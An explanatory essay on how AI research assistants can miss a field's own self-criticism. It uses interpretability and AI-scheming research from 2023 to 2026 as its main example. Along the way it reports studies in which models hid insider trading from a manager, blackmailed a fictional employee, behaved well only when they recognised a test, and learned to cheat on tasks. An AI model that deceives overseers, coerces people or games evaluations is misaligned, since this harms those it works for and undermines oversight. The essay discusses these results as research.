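# Training AI research assistants to find a field's internal self-critiques before judging it

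## What the task is and why a verdict can be unfair without a false sentence

An AI research assistant is a language model that can search for sources, read them and write a report with citations. People first asked these systems for facts and now also ask them for judgements, including whether a whole research programme is sound. Most long-running programmes have members who criticise the programme's own methods, results or aims. These internal self-critiques often lead researchers to drop or narrow a claim. An assistant that misses them can attack a position that nobody in the field still holds, or present as new an objection that members raised and answered long ago. One remedy is to train assistants to look for self-critiques before judging. Few experiments have tested this whole task, so most of the evidence comes from work on its parts.

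In an invented case, a foundation officer asks an assistant in December 2026 whether to fund a group that trains one language model to catch another's mistakes. The assistant finds three of the group's papers from 2023 and accurately quotes their prediction that the checking model would keep up however capable the other model became. It then cites two later experiments by outsiders in which the checker fell behind, and advises against the grant. It never opens a 2025 post in which the same researchers withdrew the prediction, explained what had gone wrong and limited the programme to tasks that a checker can break into small steps.

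Every quotation in that report matches its source, and both outside experiments are real, so a fact-checker going line by line would pass it. Yet the officer has learned almost nothing about the narrower programme, which is the one asking for money. The same gap could just as easily have made the report too favourable to the group. If the 2025 post had described a flaw that nobody has since repaired, an assistant that missed the post might have recommended the grant.

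### How a research assistant works

A developer first trains the underlying language model on a large body of text that ends at some cut-off date. The model can then write about a field without searching, but it can get later information only through search.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the assistant's work before writing to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search sends a query to a search engine and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet of text. A fetch opens one address and returns the page's content. The assistant alternates between the two until it stops, and then it writes the report. They write the report as r = f(q, D), where q is the question and D is the pool of documents the assistant has gathered. A self-critique outside D can enter the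 report only if the model recalls it from training.

Real products add components to this loop but don't change it much. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that research agents are converging on one cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. An earlier survey, *Deep Research* (2025), divides the work into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. In Claude Research, a lead agent devises a strategy and launches several sub-agents that search in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

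The model that writes the report may never see the pages it cites, so it can miss self-criticism that appears on them. In *DeepPlanner* (2025), a search returns ten results, and the browsing tool then passes on a summary of only the parts of a page that are relevant to the query, to save space. If the query was "does a checking model keep up with a stronger one", a summary of a 2023 paper will probably include the paper's prediction but may omit a note at the foot of the page saying that the authors have since changed their minds.

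### Straw men made of true quotations

Philosophers who study argument use the term "straw man fallacy" for attacking a position that the other side does not hold. Walton, in *The straw man fallacy*, traced it as a textbook entry only as far back as 1956. Walton defines it as misrepresenting someone's commitments in order to refute them. The critic must attribute position Q to a person who actually holds a different position, R, and must attack Q as though the person held it. By "position" Walton means a commitment set, the propositions that someone has taken on through what they have said in the discussion.

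Walton and Macagno (2019) discuss a simple example in *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments*. A citizen proposes banning radio and television advertisements for beer and wine because they encourage teenagers to drink. A representative of the alcohol industry replies that you cannot get people to give up drinking, although the citizen never suggested that you could.

Distortion of this sort is the textbook straw man, but a critic can be unfair without it. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, added a form that works by selection. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) explains that a critic can misrepresent the state of a whole debate by choosing a relatively weak opponent to answer. The later literature calls this the weak man, a term that also covers picking someone's weakest argument. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) illustrates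 it with local food. Advocates argue that local produce needs less petroleum-based fertilizer, travels less far and supports nearby farms. A critic shows that the fuel savings in transport are tiny and dismisses the whole movement. The critic may be right about the fuel, and the description of the argument can be "scrupulously accurate". The same paper describes the hollow man, where the critic invents a silly view and attributes it to an unnamed "some people".

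According to Aikin and Casey (2017) in *Straw man*, these forms all misrepresent the overall intellectual situation in a dispute, and only someone who already knows the correct picture can detect them. This is a problem for the foundation officer, who asked the assistant because the field was unfamiliar.

In the invented case, the assistant attacked a position that the field had abandoned. This fits none of the standard forms neatly, because the assistant did not distort the 2023 papers, pick a marginal figure or make anyone up. Real scholars complain of this too. Westen (1998), in *The Scientific Legacy of Sigmund Freud*, wrote that critics of Freud typically attack "an archaic version of psychodynamic theory" that most clinicians also consider obsolete. Westen was defending the theory, and the complaint needs some care because "we have moved on" is also a convenient way to avoid an objection.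 An old position is still a fair target if practitioners rely on it or if the new version has the same fault. But a critic has to show one of those things, which requires knowing that the position changed.

Existing tests for straw men tend to miss this form. One widely used rule of critical discussion, which Walton and Macagno take from the argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst, forbids attacking a standpoint that the other party has not put forward. The group in the invented case did publish its prediction, so the assistant did not break this rule. Walton and Macagno also offer a nine-step test, which is essentially to find the original text, compare it with the claim under attack, and clear the critic if the two are close enough. The assistant would pass this test too, because the prediction it attacked is in the 2023 papers.

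Their best historical example has the same limit. In 1961 the historian A. J. P. Taylor answered a hostile review by Hugh Trevor-Roper with an eleven-row table that set the reviewer's version of each claim beside Taylor's own words. This method exposes misquotation very well, though Trevor-Roper reasonably replied that a summary distils many passages, so no single quotation can refute it. But a table like Taylor's doesn't include dates.

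A small repair is to add the date, so that C(t) is what a group is committed to at time t. The assistant attributed a claim Q that belongs to C(2023) but not to C(2026), and then issued a verdict on the programme of 2026. Each quotation is true of its own year, but the assistant assumed, without saying so, that the group was still committed to Q in 2026. The principle behind this comes from Walton, who holds that people who are present have a privileged say over what their position is now, although what they said earlier still binds them to some degree. Researchers are seldom present when an assistant writes about them, so the assistant has to rely on the written record of their changes of mind.

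Under the principle of charity, a reader takes someone's words in the most reasonable sense they will bear. Walton gives the principle particular weight when the person being criticized cannot reply. In that case, he asks the evaluator to stay close to the text and give the absent person the benefit of the doubt.

A steelman is the strongest version of a position that a critic can construct, and it may go beyond anything the position's holders have said. Its appeal is that an objection that defeats the strongest version also defeats the weaker ones. *Don't Feed The Trolls* describes a risk of steelmanning that it calls the "iron man". In a television interview, the congressman Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended Cantor by substituting a better claim, that taxes were lower overall by the end of Reagan's term, which made the interviewer look ill-informed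 even though she had the facts right. An assistant that steelmans a research programme can likewise make the objections of the programme's internal critics seem misplaced. Strength and accuracy are different aims. An outsider's statement of a view passes the Ideological Turing Test, a check on accuracy, if the view's holders would take it for one of their own.

### Why alignment research is a hard case

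Researchers are now trying models as judges of research. *IdeaTaste* (2026), *rTaste* (2026) and *TasteVal* (2026) all test some part of research judgement. TASTE, which Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton published on Anthropic's alignment blog in August 2026, tests whether models can judge AI safety proposals. The harm an outdated view of the debate does to such a judge depends on what other information the judge has.

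In an essay on automating alignment research (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In some domains, researchers can measure progress with a number, such as a model's error at predicting internet text. Normal science is less clear-cut, since people have to decide whether an experiment was any good and what it means, but experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof still help experts move towards agreement. Conceptual research has no such numbers, experiments or formal methods, so people evaluate it by thinking and arguing, and no later result shows who was right.

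Much alignment research is normal science under this scheme, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating it. The conceptual part includes threat models, overall safety strategies and early proposals for supervising very capable systems, such as the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues to have AIs debate. Carlsmith thinks humans have a weak record of evaluating conceptual work, and points to stubborn disagreements in philosophy, futurism and politics. The boundary between the two kinds of research moves, though, and researchers have become better able to test ideas about deceptive models and supervision that were once purely theoretical.

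In the invented case, a stale verdict would do limited damage if the foundation could settle the matter by running a benchmark, because the next run would correct it. But if the programme is conceptual, the current state of the argument is most of the evidence, and an assistant that misses the group's own retraction has missed a large part of it. Asking an expert may not help the officer either. Carlsmith notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, and that some consider conceptual work the only kind that matters while others consider it irrelevant. An assistant that reads mostly one camp will probably return that camp's verdict.

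Empirical work also needs self-criticism, though less urgently. A measurement can give the same result every time and still capture something other than what the experimenters think, and the people who designed it are well placed to notice.

The officer can open the link to check a self-critique that the assistant reports, but if the assistant reports finding no serious internal criticism, the officer can check that only by repeating the search.

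### Where the self-criticism drops out

A self-critique has to pass through six stages to affect a verdict. Yu and colleagues give some idea of how often assistants fail at several of them. They ran agents on existing benchmarks and had GPT-5 label what went wrong in each run. The tasks were factual puzzles and general reports, not verdicts on a field, and the models are no longer recent, so the counts are better evidence of where failures occur than of how common they are today.

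1. *Recorded.* Someone in the field has to put the criticism where a search can reach it. A doubt that researchers raise only in conversation is lost before the assistant starts.
2. *Retrieved.* The assistant has to issue a query that brings the criticism up, and keep searching long enough. On 100 tasks from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, the label "ineffective query" applied to 41 runs by GPT-5-mini and 47 by MiroThinker-30B, an open model. On another benchmark GPT-5-mini stopped too early in 75 runs of 100.
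3. *Read.* The assistant has to open the page. On BrowseComp the two models relied on snippets in 20 and 17 runs.
4. *Used.* What the assistant has read must enter its reasoning. MiroThinker-30B overlooked useful evidence that it had already retrieved in 12 BrowseComp runs, GPT-5-mini in only 2.
5. *Stated fairly.* The report has to give the criticism, and any reply to it, in a form its authors would recognise. A nearby failure is filling gaps with claims that the sources do not support, which occurred in 25 of 100 reports from one research system and 80 of 100 from another.
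6. *Weighed.* The verdict has to change if the criticism warrants it. The same two systems neglected contradictions between sources, or leaned too heavily on one source, in 10 and 23 reports.

Losses at these stages compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six stages independently keeps 90% of self-critiques. Then about 53% (0.9⁶) reach the verdict, and perfect retrieval would raise that only to 59%. The stages are probably not independent, since a critique in an obscure forum thread is both hard to find and easy to discount once found. Obscure self-critiques should therefore be lost more often than average, and famous ones less often.

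## Where a field records its criticism of itself, with interpretability research as the example

How hard a self-critique is to find depends a good deal on where its author put it. The obvious place is a paper's limitations section, which an assistant can read once it opens the paper, but people who cite the result often omit the caveat. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) gives examples from research on AI scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers don't want. In one study, a model managing a stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and sometimes hid this from its manager. The researchers wrote that this was a single example, meant only to show that the behaviour can occur. In another study, a model blackmailed a fictional employee. The researchers acknowledged in the supplementary materials that their scenario had closed off other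 ways of reaching the model's goal.

Negative results are harder to find, because researchers often think a failed method isn't worth a paper. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a technique their team had worked on for much of the previous year performed worse than a much simpler one. They thought the results didn't suit a paper and posted them on a forum instead.

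Some conferences publish reviewers' reports alongside each paper, including objections the authors had to answer. A field that publishes mainly through blogs and preprints has few such reports. Summerfield and colleagues could not find formal peer review for any of the primary studies they discuss as evidence of scheming. Lists of open problems are easier to find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT and many other institutions. Such lists tend to describe weaknesses as future work, so a search for "criticism" or "flaw" may miss them.

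Alignment researchers also often argue in forum posts. The best answer to a post is often a comment further down the same page, which has no title of its own for a search engine to match. Talks and podcasts are searchable only if someone transcribes them. Some disagreement is never written down, or appears years later as an aside.

### How much criticism researchers write, and who sees it

Explicit criticism makes up a small share of citations. In *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015) had immunologists label 15,000 citing sentences by hand, marking a sentence as negative if it reported a failed replication, a disagreement or an inconsistent result. A classifier trained on these labels then sorted all 762,355 citations in ten years of the *Journal of Immunology* and marked about 2.4% as negative. Still, 7.1% of the cited papers had received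 at least one negative citation.

Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, covered many more fields with a stricter method. They searched about four million articles for phrases such as "no consensus" and "controversy", after checking more than 3,000 sentences by hand to find which phrases reliably signal disagreement. These phrases appeared in 0.31% of citing sentences overall, 0.61% in the social sciences and humanities, and 0.06% in mathematics and computer science. These are minimum figures, because the team dropped any phrase that was right less than 80% of the time. Machine-learning researchers also tend to dispute a method by publishing a better score, which no list of phrases would catch. Across the articles, authors disagreed with other people's work 2.4 times as often as with their own.

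Even a formal rebuttal in a leading journal reaches few of the people who use the paper it rebuts. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, gathered more than 3,000 critical letters from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and the *Physical Review* journals. Journals publish these letters to dispute an earlier paper. The team compared each criticised paper with a similar one that had drawn no letter and found almost no difference in how fast citations grew over the next three years.

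The likely reason is that most readers never saw the letter. In the first years after it appeared, only about 10% of the papers that cited the target in the general journals also cited the letter. In the physics journals it was about 15%, and both shares later fell. An assistant that read five random citing papers would have roughly a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of seeing the letter mentioned. The papers that did cite the letter were mostly close to the target in topic, so specialists hear about the criticism but outsiders like the foundation officer usually don't. Chen and colleagues chose prominent journals as a best case for visibility, so a forum comment is presumably less visible.

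Criticism that fills a whole paper seems to do better. In *Did AI get more negative recently?*, a 2023 study of AI papers, those that took a negative stance towards earlier work drew more citations than the average paper of the same year. (Whether language models cite criticism more or less readily than people do is a separate question.)

### Interpretability research from 2023 to 2026

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. Many of its supporters hope it will expose a model that behaves well only because it expects to be watched.

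*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023), a long forum post published on 17 August 2023, attacks the field's reasons for existing. It argues that for nearly any safety goal, some other method works better, and that detecting deception with interpretability looks out of reach. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had ranked interpretability tools on eight levels, only the top two of which offered any means against deception. Charbel-Raphaël put the field at level two. Hubinger also pointed out that a deceptive model's computation need not involve deception when someone inspects it, just as a factory robot need not have a plan for what to do in a jungle.

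Charbel-Raphaël also doubted "enumerative safety", the idea of listing every feature inside a model and checking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to lies, for example, might only help the model recognise them. Two further complaints were that published findings might speed up the development of dangerous AI, and that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other work.

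A judge who read only this post would tell the foundation officer that interpretability had no believable route to making AI safer. That would have been a poor summary of the field even in 2023, because other researchers answered in the comments:

- Richard Ngo objected that nobody can foresee the uses of basic science, though Ngo agreed that people were probably putting too much weight on interpretability.
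- Ryan Greenblatt largely took the critic's side. Mechanistic work would probably have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful, and it was very far from doing so.
- Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind mostly agreed with Greenblatt but defended the work as a bet on creating tools that other alignment methods could use.

Hubinger also seems to have replied, in a comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that pointed out an omission. The post had accurately quoted the commenter on why interpretability struggles with deception, but it misled readers by leaving out the commenter's view that the alternatives were even harder.

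The post is also a risky guide to what the field believed. Charbel-Raphaël wrote in it that some of its claims were deliberately too strong, to start a discussion, and that nobody supported some of the ideas it attacked.

Over the next two years, much of the argument was about one tool, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a mixture of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature will stand for an idea a person can recognise. Charbel-Raphaël had been sceptical of the approach in 2023. Around the end of 2024, for the forum's annual review of older posts, Charbel-Raphaël graded each of the post's claims with a range of probability, and conceded that the autoencoders had worked surprisingly well and that the post had been too confident about them.

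Meanwhile, some researchers who worked on autoencoders were losing confidence in them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested them on probing, which means training a simple classifier to read some property off a network's internal activity. The researchers had wanted the autoencoders to win, and in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* they described being fooled repeatedly by promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a good rival method. The next month, Smith and colleagues tested whether autoencoders could help spot harmful intent in prompts unlike those used in training. Autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that work directly on the network's activity, and the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

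Neel Nanda, who runs that team, became the best-known voice of the change. In September 2025 the podcast host Wiblin introduced an interview by saying that Nanda now thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. Around the start of December the team explained its new direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda (2025) presented as a talk in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for safety, test progress on concrete tasks and try the simplest method first.

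For much of 2024, the team had scored autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a network's activity, and it now thought it had learned little from that number. It had also predicted that classifiers built on autoencoders would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be largely false. It still considered autoencoders a strong tool for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. In the acknowledgements, the team thanked Shah for having been right about many of these points well before it was, and listed Greenblatt among the people who had made them earlier. An assistant that reads only the main text would miss that the field's own critics had won part of the argument.

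The same document contains a good reply to the claim that other methods always do better. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate was 0% because the model recognised the tests and behaved accordingly. Interpretability researchers found the direction in the model's internal activity that represented "this is a test" and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. However, they used simple steering, and autoencoders did no better.

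Leo Gao of OpenAI argued against the retreat the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. In 2022 researchers had needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's group could now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the group trained new models designed to be easy to interpret, instead of explaining existing ones. He also conceded that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised. In the comments, a sceptic replied that no person could hold enough detail in mind to understand a whole model. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposed a third approach, which was to train specialised AI assistants to do the interpreting.

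*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known in advance. The February preprint reports that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. In the later conference version, three of the four leading designs recovered 7–9%, while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. So an autoencoder can reconstruct a signal fairly well and still miss nearly all of the features that produced it. This supports the DeepMind team's doubts about reconstruction as a measure of progress, though real networks may differ from artificial data.

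Researchers also still disagree about how to evaluate findings. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, proposes judging them by whether they lead to concrete decisions outside the field. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* replies that comparisons against simple methods reward whatever performs best, whether or not anyone understands the model better afterwards.

| Claim in the 2023 post | What happened to it | Status |
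|---|---|---|
| Other methods do better than interpretability | Autoencoders lost to linear probes; steering rescued a failed safety test | Partly conceded |
| Auditing for deception is out of reach | Charbel-Raphaël later called this a little too strong; Nanda saw no path to reliable detection | Open |
| Listing all features will not make a model safe | Charbel-Raphaël softened in 2024; Korznikov and colleagues found most features missing | Open, with recent evidence in its favour |
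| Publishing the research is dangerous | Charbel-Raphaël gave this less than a 10% chance of being right | Withdrawn |
| Too many junior researchers work on it | Ngo broadly agreed in 2023; training programmes have since broadened | Conceded |

A judge who stopped reading in 2023 would repeat a claim that the field's best-known critic has since dropped, and would miss the best example of the field's usefulness. One who stopped at the end of 2024 would judge the field too favorably, because the critic's most recent piece at that point was a partial apology over autoencoders, written a few months before the negative results came out.

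The entry on deception shows how hard it is to settle a question. One commenter on the 2023 post wrote that the claim was true at the time but no longer true as of 2025, citing work at OpenAI on a model that had learned to cheat on its tasks. The model showed no misalignment on the main test, yet an autoencoder feature linked to a "toxic persona" was more active in it than in the original model. The method succeeded in finding something that behaviour alone did not reveal, but this falls well short of showing that it would catch a model that was trying to hide.

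### Who counts as an insider

Most of the critics so far had worked on interpretability or close to it. "Lessons from a Chimp", which Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in July 2025, is less clearly criticism from inside the field. They compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers noted the most impressive signs and never asked how often such signs would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimp called Nim and the trainers, and discovered that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

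Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research often relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. In one widely cited study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did so, which may show only that models follow instructions. The team suggests comparing alarming scenarios with dull ones. A model told both to finish a task and to shut down may waver between the two, but it might waver just as much when choosing between two desserts. They do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely, and they say that not every criticism applies to every paper.

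Two of the people they criticised replied in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Hubinger, who had worked on the blackmail study at Anthropic, said the researchers had prominently described it as a stress test in all their discussion. Greenblatt, now chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, felt that the paper lumped careful work in with the rest. Mayne writes in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that some people thought the paper summed up what many researchers had been saying for years, while others argued in private that it missed the point. Hardly anyone could object to the paper's advice, and Mayne suspects the dispute was over how far existing studies fell short of it.

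It is debatable whether this is self-criticism. Summerfield and colleagues share the field's aim. They take the risk seriously, which is why they want better evidence, and they work at an institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. But they describe scheming researchers as a small, "tight-knit community" whose papers have overlapping authors, and they clearly don't count themselves as members.

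Co-authorship gives a graded measure of how close a critic is to the target. Catalini and colleagues counted a co-author as one step away and a co-author's co-author as two. In the first five years after a paper appeared, negative citations came disproportionately from people with such links. This is encouraging for anyone looking for internal critics, although the data come from one journal in one field.

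Insider criticism is valuable because insiders are more likely to know what their field currently claims, and they usually have something to lose by attacking it. Smith and colleagues meet both conditions, since they were reporting the failure of their own project. So does Terrace, who had once hoped to take Nim to Africa as an interpreter and whose results ended the funding for the whole field. Summerfield and colleagues know the literature well but had less to lose. An assistant can state who the critics are and where they work. It then needs to find out whether the people they criticised accepted, answered or ignored each point, which matters more to the verdict than whether the critics are insiders.

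### When one critic stands in for a field

An assistant that has learned to look for internal critics can make the opposite mistake and treat one critic's view as the whole field's. In December 2025, for example, it might have reported that interpretability researchers had abandoned the goal of understanding neural networks, when only one team at one company had changed direction. That team wrote that it couldn't rule out success for the more ambitious work, and that its members disagreed about how much of that work to do. Gao was careful to present a personal view, not that of OpenAI's interpretability team. Shah had similarly warned in 2023 that individual researchers at DeepMind held quite different views.

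Second-hand summaries can lead an assistant to misattribute a criticism. For example, the phrase "probably dead" comes from Wiblin's introduction, so an assistant that quoted it as Nanda's would be wrong.

Readers can also mistake a field's enthusiasts for the whole field. In the 2024 review, Charbel-Raphaël quotes fellow researcher Stephen Casper on a policy memo that called AI safety advocates silly on the grounds that interpretability was already solved. Casper attributed this partly to excitement over autoencoders. An assistant can guard against both errors by attributing every position to a named person or team and looking for at least one reply before calling a position the field's view.

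### Fields that publish little criticism of themselves

If an assistant searches carefully and finds almost no self-criticism, the field may be sound, or its members may be criticising each other in private. Catalini and colleagues found that scientists were less likely to cite a paper negatively if they worked within 150 miles of its authors. One of their explanations is that nearby colleagues raise objections in person, perhaps because it is awkward to do so in print.

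A field that rarely publishes negative results can come to accept false claims as fact. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* mathematically models a community that tests a claim repeatedly and updates its belief with each published result. Suppose the claim is false, and the community starts out undecided and requires strong evidence to settle the matter. Suppose also that experiments wrongly support a false claim 5% of the time and wrongly reject a true one 40% of the time. The community will still probably accept the claim as fact unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. The model leaves out a lot, such as researchers talking to each other, but it shows why a clean record is weak evidence when failures go unpublished.

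For a time, few negative results on sparse autoencoders were published, as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* remarked in February 2025. Charbel-Raphaël's review mentions in passing that some friends had tried the idea before it became popular and hadn't got it to work. Their experience would have been useful to anyone judging the field in 2023, but there was no paper about it to find. When Nanda's team announced its change of direction, one commenter thanked Nanda for writing it up, because most people "pivot quietly".

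An assistant can look for signs that researchers have quietly changed direction, such as a group that stops publishing on a method or a later paper that claims less than an earlier one. These signs are weak evidence, since people also change projects for money or out of boredom. The 2023 post includes a guess that Redwood Research had given up interpretability because other methods worked better, and an assistant should repeat that only as a guess.

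An assistant can also check the published successes directly. According to the February 2025 study, each promising result for autoencoders came from a detailed study of a single example, with comparisons to rival methods of uneven quality. An assistant could have seen this in 2024, when hardly anyone had published a criticism, by reading the successful papers and checking what comparisons each one made.

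## How search misses a field's self-criticism

An assistant can miss a self-critique that is public and free to read, because it has to write a query that brings it up. It bases its first queries on what it already believes about the field. In the foundation officer's case, the assistant remembers from training that the group expected its checking model to keep up with stronger models. It searches for "checking model keeps up with stronger model" and gets the 2023 papers, which use those words. The 2025 post is mostly about breaking tasks into small steps, so it matches the query poorly. The assistant now has several pages that match what it already believed, and it bases its next query on them.

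### Guessing first and searching to confirm

A search agent guesses from what it learned in training, then uses search to confirm the guess, a habit that *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) calls intrinsic knowledge dependence. The researchers first tested models without search tools on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. Models had four attempts at each question and passed if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5, an open Chinese model, still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly, and most of the others answered a fifth to a quarter.

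The researchers then gave six models a search tool over a fixed library, but removed every document that supported the right answer. Average success fell to 6.2%, from 26.1% with no search, even though the models could still have answered from memory. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models were probably misled by remaining documents that looked relevant but pointed to other answers. Some models may also have declined to give an answer they couldn't confirm, which would be good behaviour in a report, so the fall may overstate the problem.

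In more than half of the queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. Late in a search, the share passed 60%. After a failed search, agents often rephrased the same query. When a search did return a document that supported the right answer, the four models in this test used it within the next three rounds only 25–32% of the time. In the officer's case, an assistant that searches this way could retrieve the group's retraction and then not use it.

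The researchers also wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without tools, and with tools the models did much worse than on BrowseComp. The paper's summary gives the drop as 25–40 points, but in its full results the drop ranges from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, and nine of the eleven models lost at least 27. People solved about the same share of both sets (30% and 31%), so the new questions were not simply harder.

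All of these were factual questions with one short answer, such as the name of a software product. Nobody asked the agents to find criticism, so we can only infer that the same habit makes them miss self-critiques. I think the inference is reasonable, because a recent retraction on a little-read forum is much like an obscure fact from the last 90 days. The habit may do even more harm when an assistant judges a field. A wrong answer to a factual question will eventually conflict with the question's clues, but an outdated picture of a field can fit nearly everything the assistant reads.

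### When the question contains the wrong picture

Xiao and Yu (2026) ran a closer test in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They built small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents, some supporting the right answer to a question and some a wrong one. In some trials the user suggested the wrong answer and asked the agent to check it, and in others the user just asked the question.

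The effect depended heavily on the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the wrong suggestion cut the share of trials in which search returned any counter-evidence by 55.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 43.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly. Qwen3-Next usually still found the counter-evidence but opened it much less often. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 mostly found and opened it, but their accuracy still fell by 15–22 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable harm.

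The effects were smaller and less consistent when agents stated their own guess before searching than when a user supplied the wrong answer, which counts against a simple version of the mechanism. Models may defer to users more than they stick to their own guesses. The search tool also matched keywords, so a query that repeated the user's suggestion would have returned pages that mentioned it. Even so, *Failing to Falsify* (2026) finds confirmation bias in which evidence models choose to test, as well as in how they read it.

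The officer's wording therefore matters. People slant their questions without meaning to, and an officer might ask "Can you confirm that checking models fall behind?" instead of "What do researchers now think checking models can do?" *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with nearly 10,000 participants. People's prior beliefs weakly predicted the slant of their search terms (correlations of 0.13 to 0.34), and the slant then affected what they concluded. Participants told to search for "nuclear energy is good" ended up with more favourable views than those told to search for "nuclear energy is bad".

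In the study where people picked a food or drink to look up, only 8% said they chose their search terms to confirm what they believed. Asking people to run a second search didn't help, presumably because they slanted that one too. Showing them a broader set of results helped, and they found those results just as useful and relevant.

### Why search engines rarely bring up disagreement

Many search tools turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on the same subject get similar numbers. The tool returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. This method finds topics well but is bad at finding disagreement, because a claim and its denial are about the same subject. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and Yates (2026) edited documents to support the opposite of what they had supported, leaving the rest of the text unchanged.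 Across roughly 63,000 pairs, the embedding tools were near chance at telling the original from the edited version. BM25, a standard method that matches keywords, did substantially better.

A search tool that can't tell agreement from disagreement returns criticism about as often as it occurs among matching pages, and explicit criticism is rare. If one matching page in 40 is critical, a list of 20 results will contain no criticism about 60% of the time (0.975²⁰). The chance of finding criticism may be even lower in practice, because critics often use different words. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), a study of biomedical search, describes contradicting evidence as both rare and worded differently from supporting evidence.

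Asking for the other side doesn't fully solve this. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) uses search instructions such as "Find evidence refuting" and "Retrieve arguments against". But its embedding models still favoured documents on the same topic over documents that took the requested side, according to *MOLDCAST* (2026), which proposes a way to search for contradictions directly.

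Repeated searching may not help either, if every search uses the same tool. For *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had advanced their projects or could have done so. These papers were no closer in topic to the research question than related papers that the researchers had rejected. A single embedding search put 48% of them in its top 20 results, while agents that could search repeatedly with the same tool reached 42%. An agent built on Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5.1 reached 51%, even though the model may have seen the finished projects in training.

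Like the inspiration Kim and colleagues were looking for, a self-critique can be hard to find because its wording doesn't show that it matters to the question. *DeepStress* (2026) also found that some agents respond to bad results by narrowing their queries, for instance by searching for exact phrases. An assistant that searches for the founders' exact phrases will have trouble finding anyone who describes the problem differently.

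### How much of a field agents find

*Can Deep Research Agents Find and Organize?* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with experts. Its benchmark, TaxoBench, contains 3,815 papers that experts had sorted into categories for 72 highly cited computer science surveys. Given only a survey's topic, an agent based on OpenAI's o3 found 20.9% of the papers. Gemini found 15.2%, Grok 12.8%, and the other four agents between 3% and 7%.

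An expert's selection is an imperfect standard. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) had a language model rate the papers that researchers cite. It rated only 51% as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86–88% for the best automated rankings. Researchers were also about 2.5 times as likely as those rankings to include a direct collaborator's work. So some of the agents in TaxoBench may have found good papers that the experts left out. This is a weaker defense of an agent that misses a self-critique, because no other paper on the topic can replace a group's own retraction.

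The agents in TaxoBench are also now old. *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 search requests whose answers researchers had checked by hand. GPT-5.6-Sol found 65% of the relevant papers. It found 82% when the request named a particular setting, such as a dataset, but only 41% when the request set limits on what to include or exclude.

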